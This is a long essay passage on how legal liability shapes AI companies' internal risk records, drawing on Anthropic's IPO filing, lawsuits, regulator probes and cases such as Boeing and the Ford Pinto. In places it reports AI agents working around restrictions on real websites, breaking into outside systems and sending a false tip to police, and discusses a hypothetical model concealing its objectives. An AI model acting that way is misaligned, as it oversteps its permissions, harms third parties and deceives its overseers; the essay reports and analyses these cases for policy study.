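Seven weeks before the filing, some Anthropic employees had been much blunter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that the worry was about superintelligence.

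These remarks put the lawyers drafting the prospectus in an awkward position. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published that week, called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried to guess how they would word it. The website The State of AI wrote that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with few consequences, but that a risk factor is a legal representation. If the company understated the danger, investors could quote its own named staff against it, and if it was as blunt as they were, every future plaintiff would have a signed concession.

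Anthropic chose something in between, acknowledging in the prospectus that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". Mills called the document unusually candid. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, complaining in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both have a point, since Anthropic wrote more about catastrophe than any company before it, but less than its head of alignment science had said in public.

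The length of the list also makes it look somewhat better than it is, because risk factors concern harm to shareholders. A disaster belongs there to the extent that it would hurt the business, and Anthropic ends several of its warnings with the possible effect on its own finances or reputation. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the public gets little from this, and proposes a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else.

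Securities law has a mixed effect on internal risk records. It penalises a gap between what a company knows and what it tells investors, but the company can close that gap by putting more in the filing or less in the register. A company can easily add a paragraph to the filing about widely discussed dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons. Publishing two ambiguous results from a particular model is harder, because they might alarm customers for no good reason. But if the company keeps them only in the register, it creates a document that a lawyer can compare with the prospectus. Companies are therefore most tempted to write less about this kind of result.

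### A lawsuit made from public warnings

On 10 November, Anthropic filed the second amendment to its S-1. Two days later, four nonprofits quoted it in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the amendment for the statement about insurers, introducing it with the words "just this week". The same statement had been available in the October version for more than two weeks.

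The plaintiffs want an injunction, not damages. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court forbid business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental work, or something smarter still
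- releasing advanced models that carry a risk of catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their makers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everybody shares. A defendant's knowledge can matter a great deal to such a claim. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

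Much of the complaint's evidence that the defendants knew of the risks comes from their executives' own statements. The plaintiffs quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk comparing AI development to "summoning the demon", and Mark Zuckerberg expressing concerns about keeping control of superintelligence. They also cite a *Fortune* article about a Google DeepMind paper, which said that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

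The complaint's use of the DeepMind paper is the most worrying example for anyone who wants researchers to write freely. Altman's line seems to be at least partly a joke, since he promises "great companies" in the meantime. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, described a possible harm early enough to work on it and published the result. A lawyer at Google could reasonably cite the complaint when asking them to tone down their next paper.

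Probability estimates can also change meaning when other people repeat them. The plaintiffs report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees about a 25% risk of things going "really, really badly". Nolan gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower and much worse outcome. If journalists and lawyers can attach different events to the same executive's estimate, a researcher has some reason to leave the likelihood field in a risk register blank.

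But the plaintiffs built the case on speeches, filings, interviews and news reports, without a leaked register, so empty registers would not have spared the five companies this suit. By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. One real obstacle for the plaintiffs is that private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to fight the practice. If the case survives, with help from the public warnings, the plaintiffs can ask for the internal records.

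Public warnings also reduce how much an internal entry adds to a company's expected costs. A developer that has told investors its models may hide their objectives can no longer argue that nobody foresaw it. Suppose that, in the invented blackout example, the public warnings alone raise the chance of owing compensation from 30% to 40%, and the chance of a punitive award from 2% to 5%. The expected cost with no entry then rises from $0.68m to $1.00m. If the cost with an entry stays at $1.30m, the company breaks even on the entry by cutting the risk by 23%, instead of 48%. The entry still adds to the expected cost because it ties a general worry to a specific model and date.

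Companies can also be sued for promising to be careful. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". The users claim that this agreement to slow down illegally restrains competition. The same companies are also defending a suit that accuses them of going too fast.

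### Entries that create new duties

A company's own rules can attach immediate consequences to an entry, even if no one ever sues over it. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double, which the company defines as two years of progress at the baseline pace happening in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The threshold applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" all this, so a forecast can be enough to meet it.

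Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, which METR, an outside evaluator, thought was an understatement. In the S-1 amendment of 2 November, it said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. As Zinner points out, the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

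Because it has made this speculative judgement, Anthropic must now take up the plans its policy sets out for this stage. They include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to watch for concerning behaviour by staff and models. The company also plans ambitious security research, more systematic alignment assessments and risk reports that go to outside reviewers.

A rule of this kind has a sound purpose, because much of the evidence about the pace of research comes late, and a company that waits for benchmarks to confirm an acceleration will be making decisions about work it has already done. But the rule also makes a lot depend on what forecasters write. If an internal memo forecasts a speed-up of 2.1 for next year, somebody has to explain why the threshold doesn't apply, whereas a forecast of 1.9 raises fewer questions. An employee who wants to avoid the extra work, or spare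 the company the publicity, can lower the estimate slightly or leave it out.

Anthropic nevertheless wrote the sentence down while it was trying to sell shares. This is decent evidence that duties of this kind don't always keep a company from disclosing a risk, but it has two limitations. First, leaving the determination out of the prospectus would have been dangerous, because investors could later have sued over the omission. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the safety judgement appeared in a securities filing before it appeared in the company's voluntary channels. Second, the duties were fairly mild. The policy does not make the company stop training, and Anthropic says of its more demanding recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The sentence would have been much harder to write if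 it had obliged Anthropic to halt its research.

An entry can also show that a company has broken its own rules, as the sample entry would if it added that the team had skipped an evaluation the safety policy required. Anthropic has a procedure for staff to report such failures and a policy against retaliation. These make a report easier to write, but the report is another record of the failure. California law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a note about a missed test could embarrass the company and also become evidence that it broke the law.

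### When the regulator writes back

Regulators usually ask for more than one document. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Axios's reporting, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards. Its lawyers can compare the two to check whether the companies told customers something different from what they told their own engineers, much as investors' lawyers compare a register with a prospectus. Twelve days after the first demands, on the day Anthropic published its S-1, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding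 AI safety probe* (2026).

The European Union's AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked both companies for information about agents that had broken into outside organisations (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents. Stanciuc reported that by 6 December officials were assessing the companies' answers, and that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

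A company lawyer could take this as proof that giving regulators a document only leads them to request more. But the European rules also give companies a reason to keep good records. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading information. When the office asks questions, a developer with thin records must either admit that it doesn't know or assemble an answer from memory and risk a fine.

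The most severe response so far had little to do with any company's risk register. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards. A long pause could easily cost a frontier developer more than most damages awards. If executives believe a frank internal document could cause such a pause, they will worry more about regulators than about juries.

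Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic even if its own models did no harm. If so, AI companies partly share the risk of burdensome regulation, and one company does little to reduce it by keeping its own risk records thin, because industry-wide rules would still apply to it.

### Incidents that Anthropic reported itself

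Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

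Most of the attention went to a false tip about an unsolved murder, which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site's filters had marked the tip as spam and it apparently misled nobody, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Five weeks after the disclosure, the nonprofits listed the tip on the second page of their complaint, among examples of AI agents acting without human control.

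A cautious executive would learn from this that looking for incidents and writing them up can bring trouble. If Anthropic had not searched its logs, or had not written up what it found, the tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder. By looking, the company gave the police a grievance, reporters a story about AI and murder, and plaintiffs an example. Politicians also reacted as the wider series of incidents became public. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the AI Office's requests with the reminder that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

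But the police were complaining that Anthropic had told them late. To avoid that criticism, a company would need to keep better logs and report faster, which means writing more. The October report also can't have started the FTC's investigation, because Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, had reported the investigation on 30 September, amid scrutiny of incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. At that stage, companies were drawing at least as much suspicion for secrecy as for candour. The self-report may have widened the investigation, but the order of events doesn't show whether it did.

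### Are the warnings advertising?

A different complaint is that AI companies like talking about catastrophe. The State of AI calls Anthropic's warnings a form of product differentiation that marks the company out as the safety-conscious lab, and says that warning about the technology while building it faster has been commercially useful. Ortutay similarly observes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety.

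This is probably partly true of grand and distant dangers. A chief executive who talks about superintelligence sounds far-sighted, and no customer cancels a contract over it. But it doesn't explain the prospectus well, where Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems and that it had failed to notice its own acceleration in time. Such admissions help competitors' salespeople more than Anthropic's. They may also raise the company's insurance costs, since insurers read prospectuses. Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* treated the filing as a message to insurers as well as investors.

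Because warnings of catastrophe are suspected of being marketing, fear of the press discourages specific entries like the sample one much more than general ones. Reporters have heard so many warnings about the end of humanity that another is barely news, but an internal note about two odd test results on a product that people use at work would be. General entries, though, are not much use to the person deciding whether to run a third test.

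Candour can also build trust, which would make writing down a risk less damaging to a company's reputation. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) found a similar effect in mock trials in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, where damaging evidence did less harm to a party whose own side revealed it first. Anthropic's experience in October was less encouraging, but it may not be a fair test, because the company spoke about the Philadelphia tip two months late, after the FTC had begun asking questions. Nobody has measured whether customers or officials trust Anthropic more than they would if it had kept quiet.

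Employees give the clearest sign of trust, and their trust makes it harder for a company to write less later. Coxon joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and publicly resigned within months over how fast it was moving. A developer that recruits people by promising frankness about catastrophe will employ many people like Coxon. They will notice when somebody removes an entry from the risk register, and some of them know how to reach reporters.

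## The case that a silent record is the greater danger

An employee who notices that somebody has removed an entry from the risk register can describe it to a plaintiff's lawyer as easily as to a reporter. Those who want companies to record more risks often begin with this point. They accept that a jury may one day see the sample entry, but argue that a court can hold the company responsible for a risk it never recorded, and that a company which wrote nothing will have little to show in its defence.

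### What a company should have known

A plaintiff in a negligence case doesn't have to prove that the company knew of the danger, only that a reasonable company in its position would have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Courts set this standard high for manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, so they had to keep up with the science and test their own products. Not having read the medical research was no defense.

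For years, researchers, including some at frontier developers, have published papers on models that conceal their objectives. In the invented blackout case, an expert witness could prove from those papers alone that the danger was foreseeable. The sample entry would add little to that proof, and a developer with an empty register would have to explain why it had never considered a problem its own staff had written about.

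Pointing out that other developers keep no such records either would not help much. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat lost its cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. They think a court could reason similarly about the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. A companion document suggests that companies have a plan to halt any system that poses unacceptable risks. They conclude that many developers already appear to be in breach of a duty of care, but that conclusion is too quick. A voluntary standard is only evidence of reasonable practice, and although a plan to halt a system costs little to write, it is expensive to carry out.

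Constructive knowledge also has limits that favour silence. It covers the general danger but not two odd results from a particular model. It can't support punitive damages that require conscious disregard, so a company that mainly fears punitive damages still has a reason not to record a risk.

### Witnesses, gaps and deleted files

Even if nobody wrote the entry, the researcher can still testify, and plaintiffs can also question the company itself. Under the federal rules, the company must choose someone to speak for it on the topics the plaintiffs list, and prepare that person with the information reasonably available to it. That person can't avoid a question by saying they weren't involved. A good register makes preparing the witness fairly easy. Without one, the lawyers have to interview everybody who worked on the model and hope their accounts match.

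Those accounts may well be worse for the company than a note written at the time. After a fatal blackout, a researcher who had a slight suspicion in March may remember it as a warning that managers ignored, especially if the researcher has since resigned in protest. A dated entry that mentions "two ambiguous test results" limits how much the suspicion can be overstated later.

The company also has to get the entry admitted as evidence, which is easier if it keeps records routinely. The hearsay rule rarely stops plaintiffs from using such an entry, but it does apply when the company offers the entry in its own favour. The usual way round the rule is the exception for business records, which someone with knowledge must have made at about the time of the events, as a regular practice. A register that the team updates every week can qualify, while a single memo that an executive wrote to protect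 the company probably won't. If the company normally logs its tests but has no entry for the third, the plaintiffs can also offer that gap as evidence that nobody ran the test.

Deleting a record can be worse for a company than keeping it or never writing it. In Epic Games' antitrust suit against Google, the judge told jurors in 2023 that they could infer that the chats Google had failed to keep were unfavourable to it, and they found for Epic on every count. But a company that never wrote the sample entry has destroyed nothing, so the threat of sanctions gives companies a good reason not to delete the entry but little reason to write it. The exception is a company that told its staff what not to write, as General Motors did with its list of words to avoid, because plaintiffs can show jurors the instruction.

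### What Delaware judges made of missing records

The best evidence that missing records can be expensive comes from lawsuits against directors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, and must then oversee it. If they don't, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, but have to show bad faith. Charles Elson, a retired law professor who sits on the board of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, says in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) that nobody expected a board to be held liable under the rule.

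Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, and a shareholder sued. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court found the board's meetings "devoid of any suggestion" of regular discussion of food safety (quoted in Hunton's *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk*). Managers had given the board some favourable information but not important reports that were less favourable. The court inferred that no board-level monitoring system existed and let the suit go ahead. The case became the first oversight claim of its kind to reach trial, in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable", although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

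Boeing allows a before-and-after comparison because the same judge, Morgan Zurn, ruled on two shareholder suits. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Zurn (2021), in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*, let shareholders sue the directors. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular safety reporting at the time of the crashes. The case settled for $237.5m, and Boeing created a safety committee. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the claims.

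The new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the papers it received included "Risk Register Reports". The shareholders had obtained the board's papers and filled 95 pages of their complaint with concerns from them. Because the complaint relied on those papers, Zurn could also read the rest of them, and they often helped the directors. For example, a presentation from December 2022 marked staffing, quality and the supply chain as yellow or red risks to production, and showed that managers had delayed their production targets by months.

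Zurn declined to turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Even a report that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps, with no meaningful improvement yet, was not a red flag, because managers were investigating the causes and retraining people. A red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. By that standard, the sample entry would be a yellow flag at most.

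Corporate lawyers have responded by advising boards to document their oversight. Weil Gotshal (2021) recommended doing so in a form that boards can show to shareholders. After *Marchand*, Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) told directors, "Be sure your efforts and records reflect this clear priority." Wachtell Lipton (2026) described a good-faith oversight effort, "appropriately documented", as protection against liability. An AI company can therefore receive conflicting advice that its directors should write things down and that its engineers should be careful about doing so.

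Delaware has since narrowed the range of internal documents shareholders can demand, mostly to formal board papers. But if a company has no minutes, a court can order it to hand over the nearest equivalent, which may well be e-mails. A board that avoids minutes because it fears who will read them could therefore have to disclose something written much less carefully.

The Boeing rulings, though, are less reassuring for the engineer's employer than they look, because they concern directors' liability to shareholders, not the company's liability to people it has hurt. Zurn sat without a jury and had time to read whole presentations, whereas jurors hearing the families' claims in the blackout case would probably see one slide. Federal suits accusing Boeing of misleading investors also survived motions to dismiss.

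Zurn also distinguished legal risk, where directors have no discretion to break the rules, from business risk, where courts defer to directors. Many speculative dangers from AI would count as business risks unless a statute applies, such as California's requirement that large developers follow their published safety frameworks. Some developers are incorporated outside Delaware, such as SpaceX in Texas, where the law presumes that directors act in good faith.

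The Boeing case also shows how a missing record can endanger people who will never sue anyone. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that workers had removed the door plug's bolts for a repair and made no record of it. No paperwork indicated that the plug needed inspection, and nobody inspected it before the aircraft left the factory.

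### How far other industries support the argument

Kierans and colleagues draw on four industries to extend the argument from directors to whole companies.

The best evidence for this case is Decker and Rauhut's nuclear research with judges, attorneys and insurers, which suggests that good governance records could considerably reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. The research relies on informed opinion about how courts would rule rather than data on past rulings. American law also caps what the nuclear industry can owe after an accident, so its insurers are judging a bounded loss, while AI developers have no such cap.

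The aviation software standard DO-178C requires documentation throughout development. Kierans's group says this reduces uncertainty about liability but gives no figures, and because every company must comply, there are no companies that documented less to compare with. In cybersecurity, companies report flaws to a shared catalogue and get time to fix them before attackers find out. That works because most software flaws can be patched, but Kierans's group acknowledges that a model's dangerous capabilities often can't be.

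In healthcare, by contrast, injured patients struggle to show whether the doctor or the AI system was at fault. The group treats this as a reason for more transparency, and for patients it is a good one. But a developer that cares only about its legal costs could conclude that opacity helps keep them down.

None of the four case studies compares the damages paid by similar companies, some with fuller records than others. Transparency may still lower a developer's liability. The two Boeing rulings are better evidence of that, although they concern only directors.

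### Europe's new product liability rules

Injured people in most of Europe have had much less access to companies' documents than American plaintiffs. The EU's Product Liability Directive changes this for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, and courts in any country that misses that deadline will have to apply the older rules for a while.

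The directive covers software, including AI systems. A manufacturer must pay for death, injury and some damage to property and data if its product was defective, however careful the manufacturer was. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim compensation, so in the blackout case the victims' families could claim but the power company could not.

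A claimant first has to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Kierans and colleagues thought it unclear whether European plaintiffs would see developers' documents after the EU dropped a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025, but the product rules now give injured individuals a way to obtain them.

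A company can't disclose an entry that nobody wrote, so an empty register doesn't trigger this presumption. But the court also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. It can presume the link between the defect and the harm in the same way. Claims about an AI model's hidden objectives are an obvious candidate. The company may rebut the presumption, but it needs evidence about how it tested the model, and with an empty register it may have none.

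The entry itself also creates less legal risk in Europe. Liability doesn't depend on what the company knew, and the directive provides for compensation without punitive damages. The main exception resembles the state-of-the-art defence that some American courts allow. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible when the product went on the market or while the company still controlled it. The company's own ignorance is therefore irrelevant. A developer that keeps control of its model by updating it may have to follow the research for years. Member states can also withdraw the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the previous directive.

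A risk record could support this defence or defeat it. If the developer ran the best tests available, logged its methods and still couldn't distinguish concealment from noise, it has dated evidence of how little anyone could have found out. But if the third test clearly showed the model hiding its actions, the company had discovered the defect, so the defect was discoverable.

The sample entry falls between these cases. The families would argue that a better test would have shown whether the defect existed, and the company would reply that suspecting a defect is different from discovering it. Experts would have to decide whether a better test existed at the time, which would be easier if they had a description of the tests the company ran. A developer with no record has to prove that nobody could have found the defect, without any evidence that it looked for one.

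### The sample entry, rewritten

The original entry combined a worry with a mention of two tests and left out what anyone meant to do. A more useful version might read:

> Observation: The model took a step missing from its written plan in 3 of 100 runs on 3 March and 2 of 100 on 5 March.
>
> Hypothesis: The model may be concealing its objectives, or it may just summarise badly.
>
> Confidence: Low. We have no basis for a probability.
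>
> Decision: We will run a third test that asks for every step. Until then, the model stays in the closed test environment.
>
> Owner: Head of evaluations
>
> Reason: If the gaps disappear, poor summarising is the more likely cause. Stopping the research would not tell us which explanation is right.
>
> Review: 20 March, and again before anyone outside the company uses the model.

The decision and the reason help the defence most, as long as somebody ran the test. They let the company's lawyer show the jury both the worry and the company's response, much as Boeing's directors could point to the second half of the presentation. The confidence line makes it harder to argue that the company knew its model was deceptive. The observation matters less in court, because the test logs would contain the same figures.

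Plaintiffs could still quote the hypothesis, "It may conceal its objectives", in their closing argument, so a nervous lawyer might suggest writing "plan formatting irregularities" instead. That would be concealment, because a release committee that read the substitute wording would have no reason to keep the model in a closed environment.

An edit is fair if a colleague who reads the new version would take the same precautions as one who heard the researcher describe the worry aloud. Changing "the model is lying to us" to "it may conceal its objectives" is fair, because nobody has established that the model is lying. Deleting the alarming explanation and keeping the harmless one is not, and neither is writing "low" when the researcher's confidence is moderate. The last two edits also put the company at legal risk, because plaintiffs who obtain both drafts can argue that it understood the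 danger and hid it.

The review line may help or hurt the company. In the blackout story, the third test was ambiguous too, and the company released the model. Under the rewritten entry, somebody would have had to reopen the question before release and record a new decision, perhaps to supply the model only together with a separate log of its actions that the operators could check. Doing so would have given the company a decent defence and might have prevented the blackout. If nobody reopened the entry, the plaintiffs could point to a named owner and a rule that the company set for itself and broke.

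### When an ignored entry is worse than none

Defence lawyers reply that companies are bad at following up, and that recording a risk and then not acting on it is worse than not recording it. This is often true in American damages cases, most clearly when the entry describes the particular fault that later caused the harm, a cheap precaution was available, senior people read the entry, and the company did nothing. Such an entry can turn a case about carelessness into one about conscious disregard. An entry that recommends a precaution is even more dangerous if the company rejected it without explaining why.

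The figures below are invented to illustrate how much depends on follow-up. In the earlier version of the blackout example where the company has already warned the public about the general danger, writing nothing has an expected legal cost of $1.00m. Suppose an entry with proper follow-up cuts the risk of an accident by a fifth, and lowers the chance of owing the $2bn in compensation from 40% to 38% and the chance of owing the $4bn punitive award from 5% to 4%. Suppose also that an ignored entry leaves the risk of an accident unchanged but raises those chances to 50% and 20%.

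| | Chance of accident | Expected award after an accident | Expected cost before anything happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 1 in 1,000 | $1.00bn | $1.00m |
| Entry with follow-up | 0.8 in 1,000 | $0.92bn | $0.74m |
| Ignored entry | 1 in 1,000 | $1.80bn | $1.80m |

With these numbers, the company gains from recording risks only if it follows up at least three-quarters of its entries, and the threshold would be higher if the table included the cost of that work. A disciplined safety team could manage that, but a team with 300 open entries and four engineers might not, and its lawyers would then have a reasonable objection to recording risks.

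But the company can follow up without solving the problem. Boeing's managers tried and failed to stop the false certifications, and the judge still gave the directors credit for the attempts. The company can also accept a risk and explain why, as long as it could defend the explanation in public. A note that the third test would take two days and delay a product launch would be worse than leaving the entry blank.

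The lawyers' reply is also weaker outside American damages cases. Under the European rules, ignoring an entry doesn't add a punitive award. Even in America, the reply concerns the company's interests. For everyone else, an ignored entry is usually better than none, because somebody can still act on it later.

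## Whether internal safety documents decide cases and raise awards

The blackout tables are based on the assumption that a written concern about a risk makes jurors more likely to find against a company and more willing to punish it. Most defence lawyers believe this, and many would cite the Ford Pinto case as proof. The Pinto litigation shows how an internal document can hurt a company, but the jurors probably did not see the document most people remember.

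### The report that made the Pinto famous

The Pinto was a small, cheap car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could puncture it. In 1973, two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives it would save. Four years later, Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) made their figures public. A safety change would prevent 180 deaths from burns, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Grush and Saunby valued this as

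(180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) = $49.5m

The change would cost $11 a vehicle on 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, or about $137m, nearly three times its estimated benefit.

Ford used Grush and Saunby's analysis to argue against a proposed federal rule, not, as the popular story has it, to decide that paying for deaths was cheaper than fixing the Pinto. The analysis dealt with leaks when a car rolls over, not when another car hits it from behind. The 12.5 million vehicles were roughly a year's sales for the whole industry, and the Pinto had already been on the market for more than two years. The $200,000 came from the government, which had published almost exactly that figure as the cost to society of a road death.

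Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, compared the legend with the trial record in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He concluded that the famous report does not show Ford weighing lives against dollars when it designed the Pinto. Ford may still have done so, but proving it would require other evidence.

### What the Ford jurors saw

The best-known trial followed an accident in California in May 1972. A six-month-old Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In 1978, the jury awarded Grimshaw $125m in punitive damages on top of about $2.5m in compensation. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5m, and an appeals court upheld the smaller sum.

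Tamura's (1981) appeals court opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* discusses several internal documents that Ford had tried to keep out of evidence. The cost report at issue was a different one, Exhibit 125, which Ford's engineers had presented to senior managers in April 1971, six months before the company built Gray's car. The engineers estimated that a protective "flak suit" for the fuel tank, or a bladder inside it, would cost $4 to $8 a car, and they recommended waiting until 1976 to add either. Tamura puts the saving from waiting at $20.9m, although the passage quoted in a footnote gives $10.9m.

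Ford's engineers called their estimates "based heavily on judgment" and hoped that further work would make the extra parts unnecessary. These caveats did little to help Ford. Tamura held that jurors could reasonably infer that managers knew they could make the Pinto's fuel system safe for a few dollars and delayed doing so to save money. This suggests that calling a risk "ambiguous" may do little to protect an AI company.

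But Exhibit 125 was only part of the evidence. Ford had crash-tested the Pinto and its prototypes, and tanks had leaked at about 21 miles per hour, but modified versions it tested did not leak. Tamura lists the prices of possible improvements, including a set costing $15.30 a car that would have kept the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The jurors therefore had evidence of a known mechanism, failed tests and a cheap remedy, none of which exists for the sample entry.

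Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, also testified for the plaintiffs. He said that top managers approved the car knowing about the danger and the cheap fixes. He also recalled conversations from 1968 or 1969 in which two engineers complained that management would not change the design if it cost money. A jury could hear about those complaints even if no one had written them down.

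Nobody knows how much Exhibit 125 added to the award. Ford complained that Grimshaw's lawyer had misread it as showing a $100m saving and had asked for that sum in punitive damages. Tamura was not sure that the lawyer was referring to the exhibit. The trial judge thought it might supply a rational basis for the $125m, but expressly declined to suggest the jurors had used it.

Schwartz warns against treating the opinion as a neutral history, because an appeals court has to read the evidence in favour of the side that won. Ford argued at trial that the other car had been going more than 50 miles per hour, too fast for even a state-of-the-art fuel system to survive, and there was much evidence on both sides. Schwartz's account is much less damning than the legend, but it still reflects badly on Ford. He found it plausible that Ford had rejected about $9 worth of improvements mainly because of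 their cost, knowing that this would make some deaths more likely.

The most useful part of the opinion for anyone recording speculative risks is its distinction between "possible" and "probable" results. The trial judge had told jurors that they could infer malice, which punitive damages required, if Ford consciously disregarded the "possible results" of its conduct. Ford objected that this would condemn almost every design, since a safer one is almost always possible. Tamura agreed that the accurate test was the probability of injury, but upheld the verdict because the plaintiffs had argued that injury was virtually certain. California has since rewritten its statute, but its courts still ask whether a defendant knew of the "probable dangerous consequences" of its conduct, and the sample entry records only a possibility.

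Ford did better in Indiana, where three teenage girls died in 1978 after another vehicle hit their Pinto from behind. Ford faced three charges of reckless homicide (Becker and Jipson, 2000, *The pinto legacy*), and the jury acquitted it. According to Overlawyered, a blog critical of such lawsuits, Ford showed the jurors evidence, excluded by the judge in *Grimshaw*, that the Pinto was no more likely to explode than other small cars. The acquittal doesn't clearly show how much that evidence mattered, because prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the Indiana judge kept out most of the internal documents they offered.

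### Ivey's memo and the price of a life

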